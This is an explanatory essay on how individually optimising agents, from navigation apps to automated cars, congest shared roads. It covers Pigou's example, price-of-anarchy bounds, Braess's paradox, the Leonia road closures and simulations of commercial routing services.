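# Who Bears the Costs When Many AI Agents Share a Human Commons

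## How traffic models show who pays for congestion

A commons is a resource that many people share, that no one person owns, and that gets worse for all its users as use grows. City roads are the standard example. When one more car joins a busy street, the cars behind it arrive a little later, but its driver does not bear that delay. Computer networks and public web services work in much the same way.

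Until recently, people made nearly all the choices that congest shared resources such as roads and servers, but software now makes a growing number of them. Navigation apps pick routes, automated cars drive them, and AI agents (programs that choose and take actions on their own to pursue a goal for someone) send requests to servers that people also depend on. An agent can serve its user well and still slow everyone else down. How much it slows them, and whether its user's gain makes up for their loss, can largely be calculated, and economists and traffic researchers worked out most of the math long before AI agents existed. The British economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920.

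### An agent that serves one user

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to act as people intend, which leaves open whose intentions count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its externalities, which are the costs or benefits a choice imposes on others who had no say in it. Social alignment is more demanding because the system's goals must include the welfare of everyone it affects.

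Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show why the difference matters. In the first, a developer wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names and addresses. Direct alignment failed because the developer did not get what he wanted. In the second, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. Better engineering could fix the screener, but it would not help with the recommender, which already does what its operator asked. For problems of that kind, Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and other outside intervention.

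An individually aligned agent does what its own user wants, whatever the effect on others. The user need not be selfish. A driver who minds holding up strangers could in principle have an agent that also counts the strangers' delay. But most people ask a navigation app for the quickest route, and an app that finds it is individually aligned by this definition.

A traffic jam therefore doesn't prove that an app is faulty. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned. He also argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can add up to a harmful collective. His evidence for this second claim is limited. He reviews several 2026 experiments on groups of language-model agents, but grants that none establishes that the agents were perfectly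 aligned before they interacted. Traffic models fill that gap, though only in theory. The modeller fixes each driver's goal in advance and every driver pursues it without error, but the group can still end up worse off than it needed to be.

AI agents may crowd a commons faster than people do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents built on the same model often make the same choice in situations where people's choices would vary. The researchers expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. They also conclude that making individual agents more intelligent or aligned does not by itself produce coordination.

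### Pigou's two roads

Two roads connect a suburb to a city centre. One is long and wide and always takes an hour. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if all of them do.

This is a congestion game, a game in which each option gets worse as more players choose it. The wide road is the limiting case, since its travel time stays the same. As long as anyone remains on the wide road, the narrow one takes less than an hour, so that person would save time by switching. Drivers want short trips, so they keep switching until everybody is on the narrow road, which then takes 1 hour. No driver can now save time by switching routes alone. A traffic pattern with that property is called a user equilibrium, or sometimes a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who stated the principle in 1952.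 It is a reasonable first guess about real drivers. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, cite laboratory experiments in which people did look for routes in this self-interested way.

The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. If a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average trip takes x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours, which is smallest at x = ½. Half the drivers then travel for 30 minutes and half for an hour, an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

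The even split makes nobody slower than at the equilibrium. Drivers on the wide road still take an hour, and the others save 30 minutes. But the split does not last if people choose freely, because everyone on the wide road can see that the narrow road is much quicker. Something has to keep them on the wide road, such as a toll on the narrow one or instructions about which road to take.

Sensible drivers produce this poor result because none of them gains by changing roads, even when the change would help the others. Suppose all 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road. If one moves to the wide road, her own trip still takes an hour, but each of the other 999 saves 3.6 seconds. Those savings add up to almost exactly an hour, though each is too small for a driver to notice.

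Let t(x) be the travel time on a road that carries x vehicles. One more vehicle lengthens each trip by about t′(x), the slope of the delay curve, so it adds about x·t′(x) to the total travel time of the others. This added time is the marginal cost, although *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), a graduate textbook, uses the term for the sum of this and the driver's own time. At user equilibrium, drivers compare routes by t(x) alone, whereas at the system optimum t(x) + x·t′(x) is equal on every route in use. For Pigou's roads that sum is 2x on the narrow road and 1 on the wide one, which gives x = ½ again. If drivers had to bear the whole sum, their selfish choices would produce the system optimum without anyone directing them. Tolls are meant to achieve this.

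### How bad can it get?

The worst possible ratio is 4/3 when delays are affine, meaning that each road's travel time has the form a + bx, with a fixed part and a part that grows in proportion to traffic. This limit doesn't depend on the layout of the network or the number of drivers. Boyles and colleagues give a short proof, in which x is the flow on a road at user equilibrium, y is its flow at the system optimum, and sums are taken over all roads.

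1. At equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. If travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no other arrangement of the same drivers could have a lower total. So Σ t(x)·x ≤ Σ t(x)·y.
2. The right-hand side equals Σ t(y)·y, which is the total at the system optimum, plus Σ (t(x) − t(y))·y.
3. On any road where x is larger than y, the term (t(x) − t(y))·y equals b(x − y)y. That expression is largest at y = x/2, where it equals bx²/4, and this is at most a quarter of t(x)·x. On other roads the term is zero or negative.
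4. So the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the one is at most the other, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

The limit on the ratio rises with steeper delay curves, to about 1.63 for quadratic delays and about 1.90 for cubic ones. There is no limit if travel time grows towards infinity as a road nears its capacity. Mixed traffic can also exceed the 4/3 limit when automated cars need less road space than human-driven ones.

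These are worst cases, and estimates for real street maps are lower. Youn and colleagues modelled the main roads of three cities, assuming that delays rise very steeply with traffic. For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 on a route across London and 1.28 on one in New York. Boyles and colleagues, citing analyses of Istanbul and Chicago, put the typical difference in total travel time at a few percent. This is compatible with the higher figures, which each describe one starting point, one destination and the traffic volume at which the ratio is worst. In the Boston model, the ratio falls to 1 when roads are nearly empty. For a whole city, a few percent looks like the safer guess. That is still a great many hours, and on particular roads the two traffic patterns can differ by much more than their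 totals do.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make everyone's trip slower at equilibrium. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either point A or point B. The narrow road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. On the other route, the road from Start to B takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

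Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go Start–A–B–End arrives in about 40 minutes. Everyone else who passes through A soon follows, because the narrow stretch from B to End takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while the old road from A to End takes 45. Once these 2,000 have switched, their trips take 20 + 40 = 60 minutes, 5 fewer than before the link opened. The 2,000 who still go from Start directly to B now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, 20 more than before, although they haven't changed their route.

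So they switch as well. With everyone on the shortcut, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and anyone who went back to an old route would need 85. By switching, the late switchers have recovered 5 of the 20 minutes they lost, but they have added 20 minutes to each early switcher's trip. All 4,000 drivers now take 15 minutes longer than they did without the link.

The link can lower the average travel time slightly, but only if few drivers take it. By the same arithmetic, the system optimum of the enlarged network puts 500 drivers on the shortcut, at 45 minutes each, and leaves 3,500 on the old routes, at 67.5 minutes each. The average is 64.7 minutes, compared with 65 without the link. Most drivers would still have reason to complain, because 3,500 of them would each lose 2.5 minutes so that 500 could each save 20.

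With fewer than 3,000 drivers, this shortcut makes everyone's trip faster. Between 3,000 and 9,000, it makes everyone's trip slower, and above 9,000 nobody takes it. Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, credit the general result to Pas and Principio, who showed in 1997 that for given delay curves the paradox can occur only in an intermediate range of demand.

Other improvements can backfire for the same reason. Boyles and colleagues describe an engineer who retimes a traffic signal to suit the current flows on two approaches. Drivers then shift towards the approach that got more green time, so the engineer retimes the signal again. Each adjustment would have been sensible if drivers had not changed routes, but because they do, the delay on each approach rises from 2.11 minutes to 2.26, then 2.43, and reaches 16.58 after twenty rounds.

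How common the paradox is depends heavily on the assumed network. Moreira and Zverovich kept Braess's five-link layout but sorted its roads into classes, from motorways down to local streets, with lower classes slower and more easily congested. The paradox was generally very unlikely in their simulations. For ten road classes with only a small difference in speed between each class and the next, they proved that its probability is at most about 1.1 percent. They also cite a contrasting 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks very probably contain roads whose removal would speed up travel at equilibrium, given the right amount of traffic. Youn and colleagues tested real street maps by closing one street at a time in a model. For one pair of endpoints in each city, travel time fell when they closed any one of 6 of the 246 streets modeled in Boston, 7 streets in London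 or 12 in New York. Closing almost any other street increased travel time or left it unchanged, and the harmful streets could differ for other endpoints.

### Seoul, Stuttgart and New York

Popular accounts often say that cities have seen Braess's paradox happen. The evidence is weak in all three of the best-known cases.

Seoul began demolishing the Cheonggye expressway in 2003 and restored the stream beneath it. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reports that traffic flow in the city then improved, and that the network researcher Anna Nagurney compared this to Braess's paradox in reverse. Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment*, a policy document from the city's side, says only that congestion was "not as severe as had been expected".

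Even if traffic did speed up, the road closure was only one of many changes. Harvard GSD's *Seoul* (2020), a case study from the university's design school, describes a mayor who pushed through a wide range of connected transport reforms in a remarkably short time. UN-Habitat's *Bus reform in Seoul, Republic of Korea* (2013) lists new bus infrastructure, a new operating system and integrated electronic ticketing among them. The Landscape Performance Series, a collection of case studies on landscape projects, reports that bus ridership rose by 15.1 percent and subway ridership by 3.3 percent between 2003 and the end of 2008, and credits the stream restoration with part of the increase. Braess's paradox assumes a fixed number of drivers who only change routes. If people left their cars at home, traffic may have eased simply because there were fewer cars on the road. *The loss of road capacity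 and self-compliance*, a study of the demolition, allowed for that possibility by measuring shifts between modes of transport as well as traffic volumes and speeds. Seoul is decent evidence that a city can lose a major road without gridlock, which is a different claim from Braess's paradox.

The Stuttgart story has become more dramatic with retelling. According to *The Braess Paradox*, a page from Nagurney's research centre, the Virtual Center for Supernetworks, a new road made traffic worse, and traffic improved only after the city tore the road up. Murchland's early report, from 1970, made a milder claim. As Moreira and Zverovich summarise it, large road investments in the city centre failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street to traffic. Either the paradox or a badly placed junction could explain that result.

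New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic reportedly flowed better than anyone had predicted. The closure was temporary, fell on a Sunday and was announced well in advance, so many drivers may have stayed away. Even Youn and colleagues, who believe the paradox is real, describe the published city cases as having "only sketchy empirical evidence". None of the three cases has everything a convincing test would need: travel times from before and after, a count of drivers showing that demand held steady, and no other large change in the same months.

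The better demonstrations of the effect come from controlled settings. Moreira and Zverovich report that in 2022 Schäfer and colleagues showed that adding a line to a laboratory-scale electricity grid made it perform worse.

### Three comparisons

Finding out who is worse off after a new routing technology arrives requires three comparisons: non-users before and after, users with non-users, and the total for everyone before and after. Studies often report only one of these, and any one alone can mislead.

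In a hypothetical town with 1,000 commuters, 600 drive on the highway, which takes 40 minutes. The other 400 know a back street that takes 20. Then the highway drivers all install a navigation agent that finds the back street. It sends only 200 of them that way, because both roads then take 30 minutes and nobody can gain by switching.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 users of the agent | 40 min | 30 min | 10 min faster |
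| 400 non-users | 20 min | 30 min | 10 min slower |
| Average of all 1,000 | 32 min | 30 min | 2 min faster |

The town's total morning commute falls from 32,000 minutes to 30,000. Users and non-users now have identical trips, so a survey taken afterwards would find no gap between them. Only a before-and-after comparison for non-users shows that 400 people lost 10 minutes each. The price of anarchy would not show this loss either, because the new equilibrium is within 1 percent of the best possible total for these two roads, 29,750 minutes.

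The measured gains and losses do not settle whether the change is good. The users gained 6,000 minutes and the non-users lost 4,000, so the users could compensate the non-users and still come out ahead, but nothing in the agent's design makes them do so. One could also argue that the 400 had no special right to a quiet back street, since it was as public as the highway. That is a fair argument about who deserves what, but it does not change the measured losses.

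A gap in travel time between users and non-users is just as hard to interpret without a baseline. If users' trips are 10 minutes shorter, they may have saved that time by avoiding a poor route, without delaying anyone else, or they may have delayed non-users by 10 minutes.

The groups also have to contain the same people throughout. Drivers who adopt an agent may live in different places or travel at different times from those who do not, and some adopt one because other people's agents have slowed their old route, as the late switchers did in Braess's network. Once everyone there had switched, there were no non-users left to compare with, and only a comparison with the 65-minute trips from before the link opened shows that everyone had lost 15 minutes.

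## Navigation apps that send each driver the fastest way

Navigation apps were the first individually aligned agents that people used in large numbers on public roads. The app compares routes to a driver's destination by current or expected travel time and recommends the quickest. Google Maps has more than 2 billion monthly users (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023, *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*), and Gaode Map had 730 million in China in 2022.

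The apps do save their users time. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora, Li and colleagues at Google simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that users saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whose route the app changed saved 12.5 percent of their time and 3.4 percent of their emissions. Traffic was light during the pandemic, and the researchers expected larger emissions savings once congestion returned. These figures cover only users, so they don't show how the apps affected everyone else.

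### How advice fills side streets

Suppose a crash slows a highway. Phones in the queue transmit falling speeds, and the app raises its estimate for the highway from 20 minutes to 35. A parallel residential street takes 25, so the app starts sending drivers there. Drivers keep diverting until both roads take, say, 32 minutes.

The first drivers to divert save about 10 minutes, but the savings shrink to almost nothing for the last, who still delay everyone already on the street. A narrow street with stop signs fills quickly, so one more car may delay other people more there than it would have on the highway. Residents who used to drive the street in 25 minutes now need 32.

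Traffic researchers use the term cut-through traffic for vehicles that pass through a neighbourhood without starting or ending their trips there. Toso and colleagues describe earlier models in which wider app use reduces traffic on main roads and increases it on secondary ones. The relief on main roads is a real benefit, but it comes from moving those cars onto secondary roads.

People without the app may also end up on different roads from people with it. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2021) models commuters who choose a route every day. Those without the app learn only from their own trips, while app users pool their travel times. The two groups can drift onto separate routes, which may waste road space and raise total travel time.

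A shared recommendation can also send more cars down a road than it can carry. Suppose 3,000 cars an hour reach a fork. The short road takes 15 minutes even when full, the long one takes 25 when empty, and each can carry 2,000 cars an hour. Drivers without the app split evenly. If a third of all drivers have the app and follow it onto the short road, that road receives exactly 2,000 cars an hour and nobody waits. If half have it, the short road receives 2,250, and a queue at the fork grows by 250 cars an hour. If everybody has it, the queue grows by 1,000 cars an hour and the long road is empty.

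This is a simple case of the model that Toso and colleagues built. The app's travel times cover the two roads but not the queue before them, so its advice never changes. Adding the queue to both estimates would not help, because it delays drivers bound for either road equally. The researchers also checked their theory in a detailed traffic simulator and concluded that high adoption of such apps is likely to make traffic worse when drivers follow the advice closely.

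Advice based on old data can make traffic swing back and forth. If an app updates every ten minutes and sends all its users to the emptier of two similar roads, that road may be slower by the next update, and the app then sends everyone to the other. But Toso and colleagues proved that traffic flows always settle in their model, where the advice responds continuously to current traffic.

### Six routing services in three Italian cities

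The broadest test of commercial services is a simulation by Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate where people drive during the Wednesday morning peak. After cleaning the data, they had 5,477 trips in Florence, 113,323 in Milan and 13,647 in Rome. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services, which look for the fastest route, a shorter one or a more fuel-efficient one.

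For each service, the researchers raised adoption from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and ran each step ten times with different randomly chosen users. To imitate people's imperfect knowledge of a city, they multiplied each road's expected travel time by a random factor between 1 and 5 and gave each non-user the route that then looked fastest.

The number of road segments that at least one car used rose very slightly until adoption reached roughly 25 to 50 percent, then fell. At full adoption, it was down 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome.

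In light traffic the services mostly cut emissions. Full adoption lowered carbon dioxide per vehicle by 2 to 5 percent in Florence and 7 to 11 percent in Milan. In Rome some services lowered it, but Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom's fastest routes raised it by 1 to 2.4 percent. In heavy traffic the results depended much more on adoption:

| City | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Result at higher adoption |
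|---|---|---|
| Florence | 70–80% | The saving shrank |
| Milan | 100% for Google Maps and TomTom, 60% for Mapbox, 70% for Bing | Google Maps and TomTom saved 19–22% at full adoption; savings from Mapbox and Bing shrank from a peak of about 12% |
| Rome | 20% for Bing, 40% for Mapbox, Google Maps and TomTom's fastest routes, 60–70% for TomTom's other two | Emissions rose above the no-app level: Bing by 9.1%, Mapbox by 4.6%, Google Maps by 2.2%, TomTom's fastest routes by 0.5% |

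Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differ because of where the extra traffic went. In Florence it moved to a main road that had spare capacity, and the benefit levelled off as that road filled. In Rome it moved to main roads that were already busy.

An experiment on an artificial street grid supports the idea that crossing traffic limits emissions savings. When all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer streets. When two streams of cars crossed in the middle of the grid, the savings levelled off.

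The simulated services moved traffic towards highways and major roads, which seems to contradict the complaints about side streets. Those roads make up about 6 percent of the three networks. Between zero and full adoption, their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence, from 10 to 26 percent in Milan and from 26 to 34 percent in Rome. The design of the simulation probably explains part of this. Simulated non-users stray onto small streets at random, so any reasonable routing method would bring cars back to the main roads. The researchers also requested routes based on typical traffic and excluded live conditions such as crashes, when a detour through a neighbourhood is most likely to save time.

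For the same reason, the advice in the simulation could not change when it caused jams. A live app would detect a jam in Rome and send some drivers elsewhere, so the increases at full adoption may be too high. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect feedback between apps and drivers to make the concentration worse. Either is possible, and the simulation can't show which is right. Its main results are also averages over all vehicles, so they don't show whether non-users lost time.

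Asking the app to save fuel does not remove the problem. Results for TomTom's fuel-efficient routes followed much the same pattern as those for its other routes. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, explains that minimising each driver's own emissions differs from minimising the total, because drivers who crowd onto the same efficient route slow one another and burn more fuel. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Antúnez and Levin in which wider use of such routes raised emissions in some cities and lowered them in others. According to *Google Maps Unveils 4 Major Updates for European Commuters* (2025), Google estimates that its fuel-efficient routing avoided 2.7 million metric tons of greenhouse gases in 2024. If that figure only adds up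 the savings from each trip, it leaves out any extra fuel that other drivers burned.

### When knowing more roads makes drivers slower

Learning about additional roads can leave a group of drivers with longer trips, even though each driver is free to ignore those roads. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that this can happen when nobody else's knowledge changes. Braess's original paradox is the special case of this effect in which all drivers have the same knowledge and a new road opens.

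One of their examples has five roads. Converted into minutes and drivers, with n standing for thousands of drivers on a road, it looks like this:

| Road | From and to | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home to the midpoint | 5n |
| B | Home to the midpoint | 7.5 + 10n |
| C | Midpoint to work | 13⅓n |
| D | Midpoint to work | 20 |
| Bypass | Home to work | 10n |

The 3,250 app users know about B, C and the bypass, and the 1,000 other drivers know about A, D and the bypass. At equilibrium, 2,500 app users take the bypass and 750 take B then C, while the other drivers take A then D. Every trip lasts 25 minutes.

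Then an update adds road A to the app.

1. The 750 users on B switch to A. If nobody else moved, their trips would fall to 18.75 minutes.
2. The extra cars on A raise the other drivers' trips from 25 minutes to 28.75, so those drivers leave for the bypass.
3. The bypass gets crowded, and some app users leave it for A then C.
4. Traffic settles with 1,500 app users on A then C, and 1,750 app users plus all 1,000 others on the bypass. Every trip now lasts 27.5 minutes.

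All 4,250 drivers lose 2.5 minutes, including the ones who received the update. Nobody uses road D any more, although it is the only road that traffic never slows down. Its former users now crowd the bypass, and road C carries twice as many cars as before. No driver can gain by switching back alone, because road A followed by road D would also take 27.5 minutes.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which road layouts rule out the paradox. In the simplest safe layout, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Joining several such layouts end to end is also safe. In any other layout, some set of delay curves produces the paradox. The five-road example is not safe because the route A then C has no road of its own. The route A then D also uses A, and B then C also uses C. Without the bypass, the example would be safe because it would be two pairs of parallel roads joined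 end to end.

Few real road networks would meet this condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But their theorem shows only that the paradox can happen for some delay curves, which is little evidence of how often it does. They also proved that differences in drivers' knowledge do not raise the worst-case price of anarchy, so the limit of 4/3 for affine delays still holds.

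A safe layout protects only the drivers who gain information. Other drivers can still lose time, as the 400 back-street commuters did in the two-road town.

### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, lies about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had cut through the town for decades, but its police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed navigation apps for a recent influx. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that the apps were regularly steering thousands of cars a day into Leonia, where Rowe had 18 officers. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), the town was concerned about slower trips for residents, public safety, and delays to police, fire engines and ambulances.

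In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets to non-residents from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day, Olohan reported in *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*. The penalty was a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail. CBS News reported that Waze and other apps showed the streets as off limits to non-residents.

The closures moved some of the cost onto other people. Local businesses complained that they were losing customers, and within a month the town promised clearer signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). Angelina Rivera, who lived on a street bordering Leonia, told The Press Group that the town's police had stopped and questioned her three times. Leonia's attorney later said that the town had never enforced the ban, News 12 New Jersey reported.

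Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her way home, sued, and the state's transport department joined her. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) struck down the closures because they affected a state road and the department had not approved them. He also weighed the harm to each side when he refused to suspend his ruling. He wrote that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier", whereas the many drivers passing through would suffer more if the closures stayed. He gave no measured travel times for either group.

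Leonia passed replacement ordinances, and the state rejected them based only on their wording. In 2020 an appeals court ordered the state to examine the town's evidence. The state did, then rejected the ordinances again, and the court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2022). The state said its traffic counts did not show that the rush-hour problems came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through town. Leonia was still relying on a traffic report from 1998, years before navigation apps. Residents clearly had a traffic problem, but neither side produced the before-and-after measurements that would show how much of it the apps caused.

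In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), Kelcie Ralph, an urban planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested that the town instead narrow streets, make some one-way and install barriers that divert traffic, so that apps would no longer recommend the shortcut. These changes need no cooperation from the app makers, but they slow residents too. *POTs* (2018), by Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, makes a general case for tools that let affected people push back against a system from outside. A company may know what its users want but nothing about the people its service harms, and even if it does know about them, it may have little incentive to help.

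### What cities and app makers did in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have mostly helped apps account for restrictions already in force. In June 2025 Google announced that Maps would extend its alerts to more than 1,000 European zones that restrict polluting cars or through traffic, and help drivers find routes around them. In July 2026 the mapping company Esri let public agencies send live road closures directly to Google Maps and Waze (Mitchell, *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*). More than 100 communities already shared closures through Esri's programme. These tools help a city only if it has the legal power to restrict the street, which Leonia lacked.

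Google also tested changing the advice itself. In each of ten US cities, Google Research picked about 100 road segments that were often congested and set the routing software to penalize routes that used them. The app then moved some trips to comparable routes. The advice changed for under 2 percent of observed trips. The penalty resembles a toll on the busy segments, except that drivers lose travel time, if anything, instead of money.

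The results appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. Speeds on the congested roads rose by 2 percent on average and travel times fell by 0.7 percent, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The gain reached about 4.6 percent where the researchers targeted highways, as in Los Angeles, but speeds across most of the cities rose by only 0.5 percent at peak times. The estimated cut in carbon emissions was about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit.

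These gains are small, but they come from real roads and from diverting very few trips. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author, warned that a larger improvement could attract more drivers and cancel itself out, which is why the team "only operated at the margin". The average gain on the relieved roads does not show how much time the diverted drivers lost, or whether traffic got worse on the roads they moved to. Those drivers had asked for their own best route, and some may have received a slightly slower one to benefit others. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the cities.

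## Automated cars that need less road space

In the traffic models so far, every car takes up the same amount of road. Automated cars may take up less because they can react faster than human drivers and so follow the car ahead more closely. A lane can then carry more cars an hour. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) cites an estimate that close following could triple a network's capacity if every car were automated.

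Extra capacity would shorten trips if everyone kept to their usual routes, but a quicker road attracts drivers from other roads, as the new link did in Braess's network. When automated and human-driven vehicles share the roads, known as mixed autonomy, these route changes can cancel the gain or even raise total travel time.

### From headway to delay

Headway is the time or distance between one vehicle and the next. Suppose cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second. A human driver leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, so each human-driven car needs 50 metres of road. An automated car that leaves a gap of half a second, or 15 metres, needs 20 metres of road.

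How much capacity this adds depends on which cars an automated car can follow closely. If its own sensors are enough, it can follow any car. If it relies on radio messages from the car ahead, it can only follow another automated car closely. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani model both possibilities. Let h be the space for a human-driven car, g the space for a closely following automated one, and p the share of cars that are automated. With sensors alone, the average car needs pg + (1 − p)h. With radio, only a share p² of cars are automated and also behind an automated car, if the order is random, so the average car needs p²g + (1 − p²)h. Speed divided by average space gives the lane's capacity:

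| Automated share | Cars per hour, sensors alone | Cars per hour, radio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 25% | 2,541 | 2,244 |
| 50% | 3,086 | 2,541 |
| 100% | 5,400 | 5,400 |

If automated cars need radio contact with the car ahead to follow it closely, automating the first quarter of cars adds only 4 percent to road capacity. Capacity would rise more if the automated cars rearranged themselves into groups, but no more than if they could follow any car closely.

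The delay function builds on a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964. With sensors alone, it becomes

travel time = t · [1 + ρ · (x/m + y/M)^σ]

where t is the travel time on the empty road, x and y are the human-driven and automated flows, and m and M are the road's capacities when all cars are human-driven and when all are automated. Typical values are 0.15 for ρ and 4 for σ. On the road in the table, M is 2.5 times m, so one human-driven car slows traffic as much as 2.5 automated ones.

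A road's degree of asymmetry is the space needed by the type of car that needs more space, divided by the space needed by the other type, so it is never below 1. A network's degree of asymmetry, k, is the highest value on any of its roads. In *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017) considered 2.5 realistic, based on earlier work on platoons (lines of cars that automatically keep short headways), and expected values between 1 and 4.

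### A price of anarchy without limit

This example uses Pigou's two roads again. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road now takes x hours when x thousand human-driven cars use it, and automated cars add no delay there. There are 1,000 human-driven cars and 1,000A automated cars, where A is at least 1.

As in the original example, all the human drivers end up on the narrow road, which then takes 1 hour. The automated cars take it too, since the wide road is no quicker, so total travel time is (1 + A) thousand hours.

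At the system optimum, the human drivers take the wide road and the automated cars take the narrow one, where their travel time is zero. (If A were below 1, it would be better to leave some human drivers on the narrow road.) The total travel time is 1,000 hours, all spent by human drivers, so the price of anarchy is 1 + A. It is 10 with nine automated cars for every human-driven one, and it grows without limit as A rises.

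All the avoidable delay falls on the passengers of the automated cars, who wait in a queue that only human-driven cars create. The human drivers gain nothing from causing this delay, because they spend an hour on the road in either pattern.

Automation has not made anyone's trip longer here. If all 10,000 cars had human drivers, the narrow road would still fill until it took an hour, and the total would still be 10,000 hours. But the best possible total falls from 9,750 hours with all human drivers to 1,000 once 9,000 of the cars are automated. The price of anarchy rises from 1.03 to 10 because selfish routing achieves none of this possible reduction. Achieving it requires some way to keep human drivers off the narrow road, such as the separate tolls for the two vehicle types that Mehr and Horowitz (2019) study in *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy*.

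### What limited asymmetry guarantees

Real automated cars take up space, so k is finite. For affine delays, Lazar and colleagues proved in 2017 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k) when k is below 4. When k = 1, the bound is the familiar 4/3.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for 4/3. Take a road whose travel time is b + a(kx + y), where x and y are the equilibrium flows of human-driven and automated cars, and suppose the corresponding flows at the optimum are u and v.

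1. The quantity to limit is a(kx + y − ku − v)(u + v), the time those u + v cars would save if traffic on the road changed from the equilibrium flows to the optimal ones.
2. For any given number of cars, the saving is largest if all of them are automated. Its maximum is then a(kx + y)²/4.
3. The road's total travel time at equilibrium is at least a(kx + y)(x + y). Since kx + y is at most k(x + y), the saving is at most k/4 of that total.
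4. The last step of the earlier proof, with k/4 in place of a quarter, then gives 4/(4 − k).

The fraction is larger here because the optimum can separate the two types of car and give a road entirely to the type that needs less space.

In 2018 Lazar and colleagues added a limit of 4k/3, which holds for any k. The table gives the lower of the two limits, along with the price of anarchy in a family of two-road examples where automated cars never need more space than human-driven ones.

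| Degree of asymmetry k | Proven limit | Two-road example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 2.5 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 1.80 |

In the example with k = 4, 1,000 human-driven cars and 2,000 automated cars choose between two roads. One road always takes 60 minutes. The other takes (4x + y)/100 minutes, where x and y are the numbers of human-driven and automated cars on it. At equilibrium, every car uses the second road, which also takes 60 minutes. If the human drivers moved to the fixed road, their trips would still take 60 minutes, but the automated cars' trips would take only 20. Total travel time would fall from 3,000 hours to 1,667. So even without the extreme assumption that automated cars add no delay, selfish routing can increase total travel time by much more than the one-third that the 4/3 bound allows.

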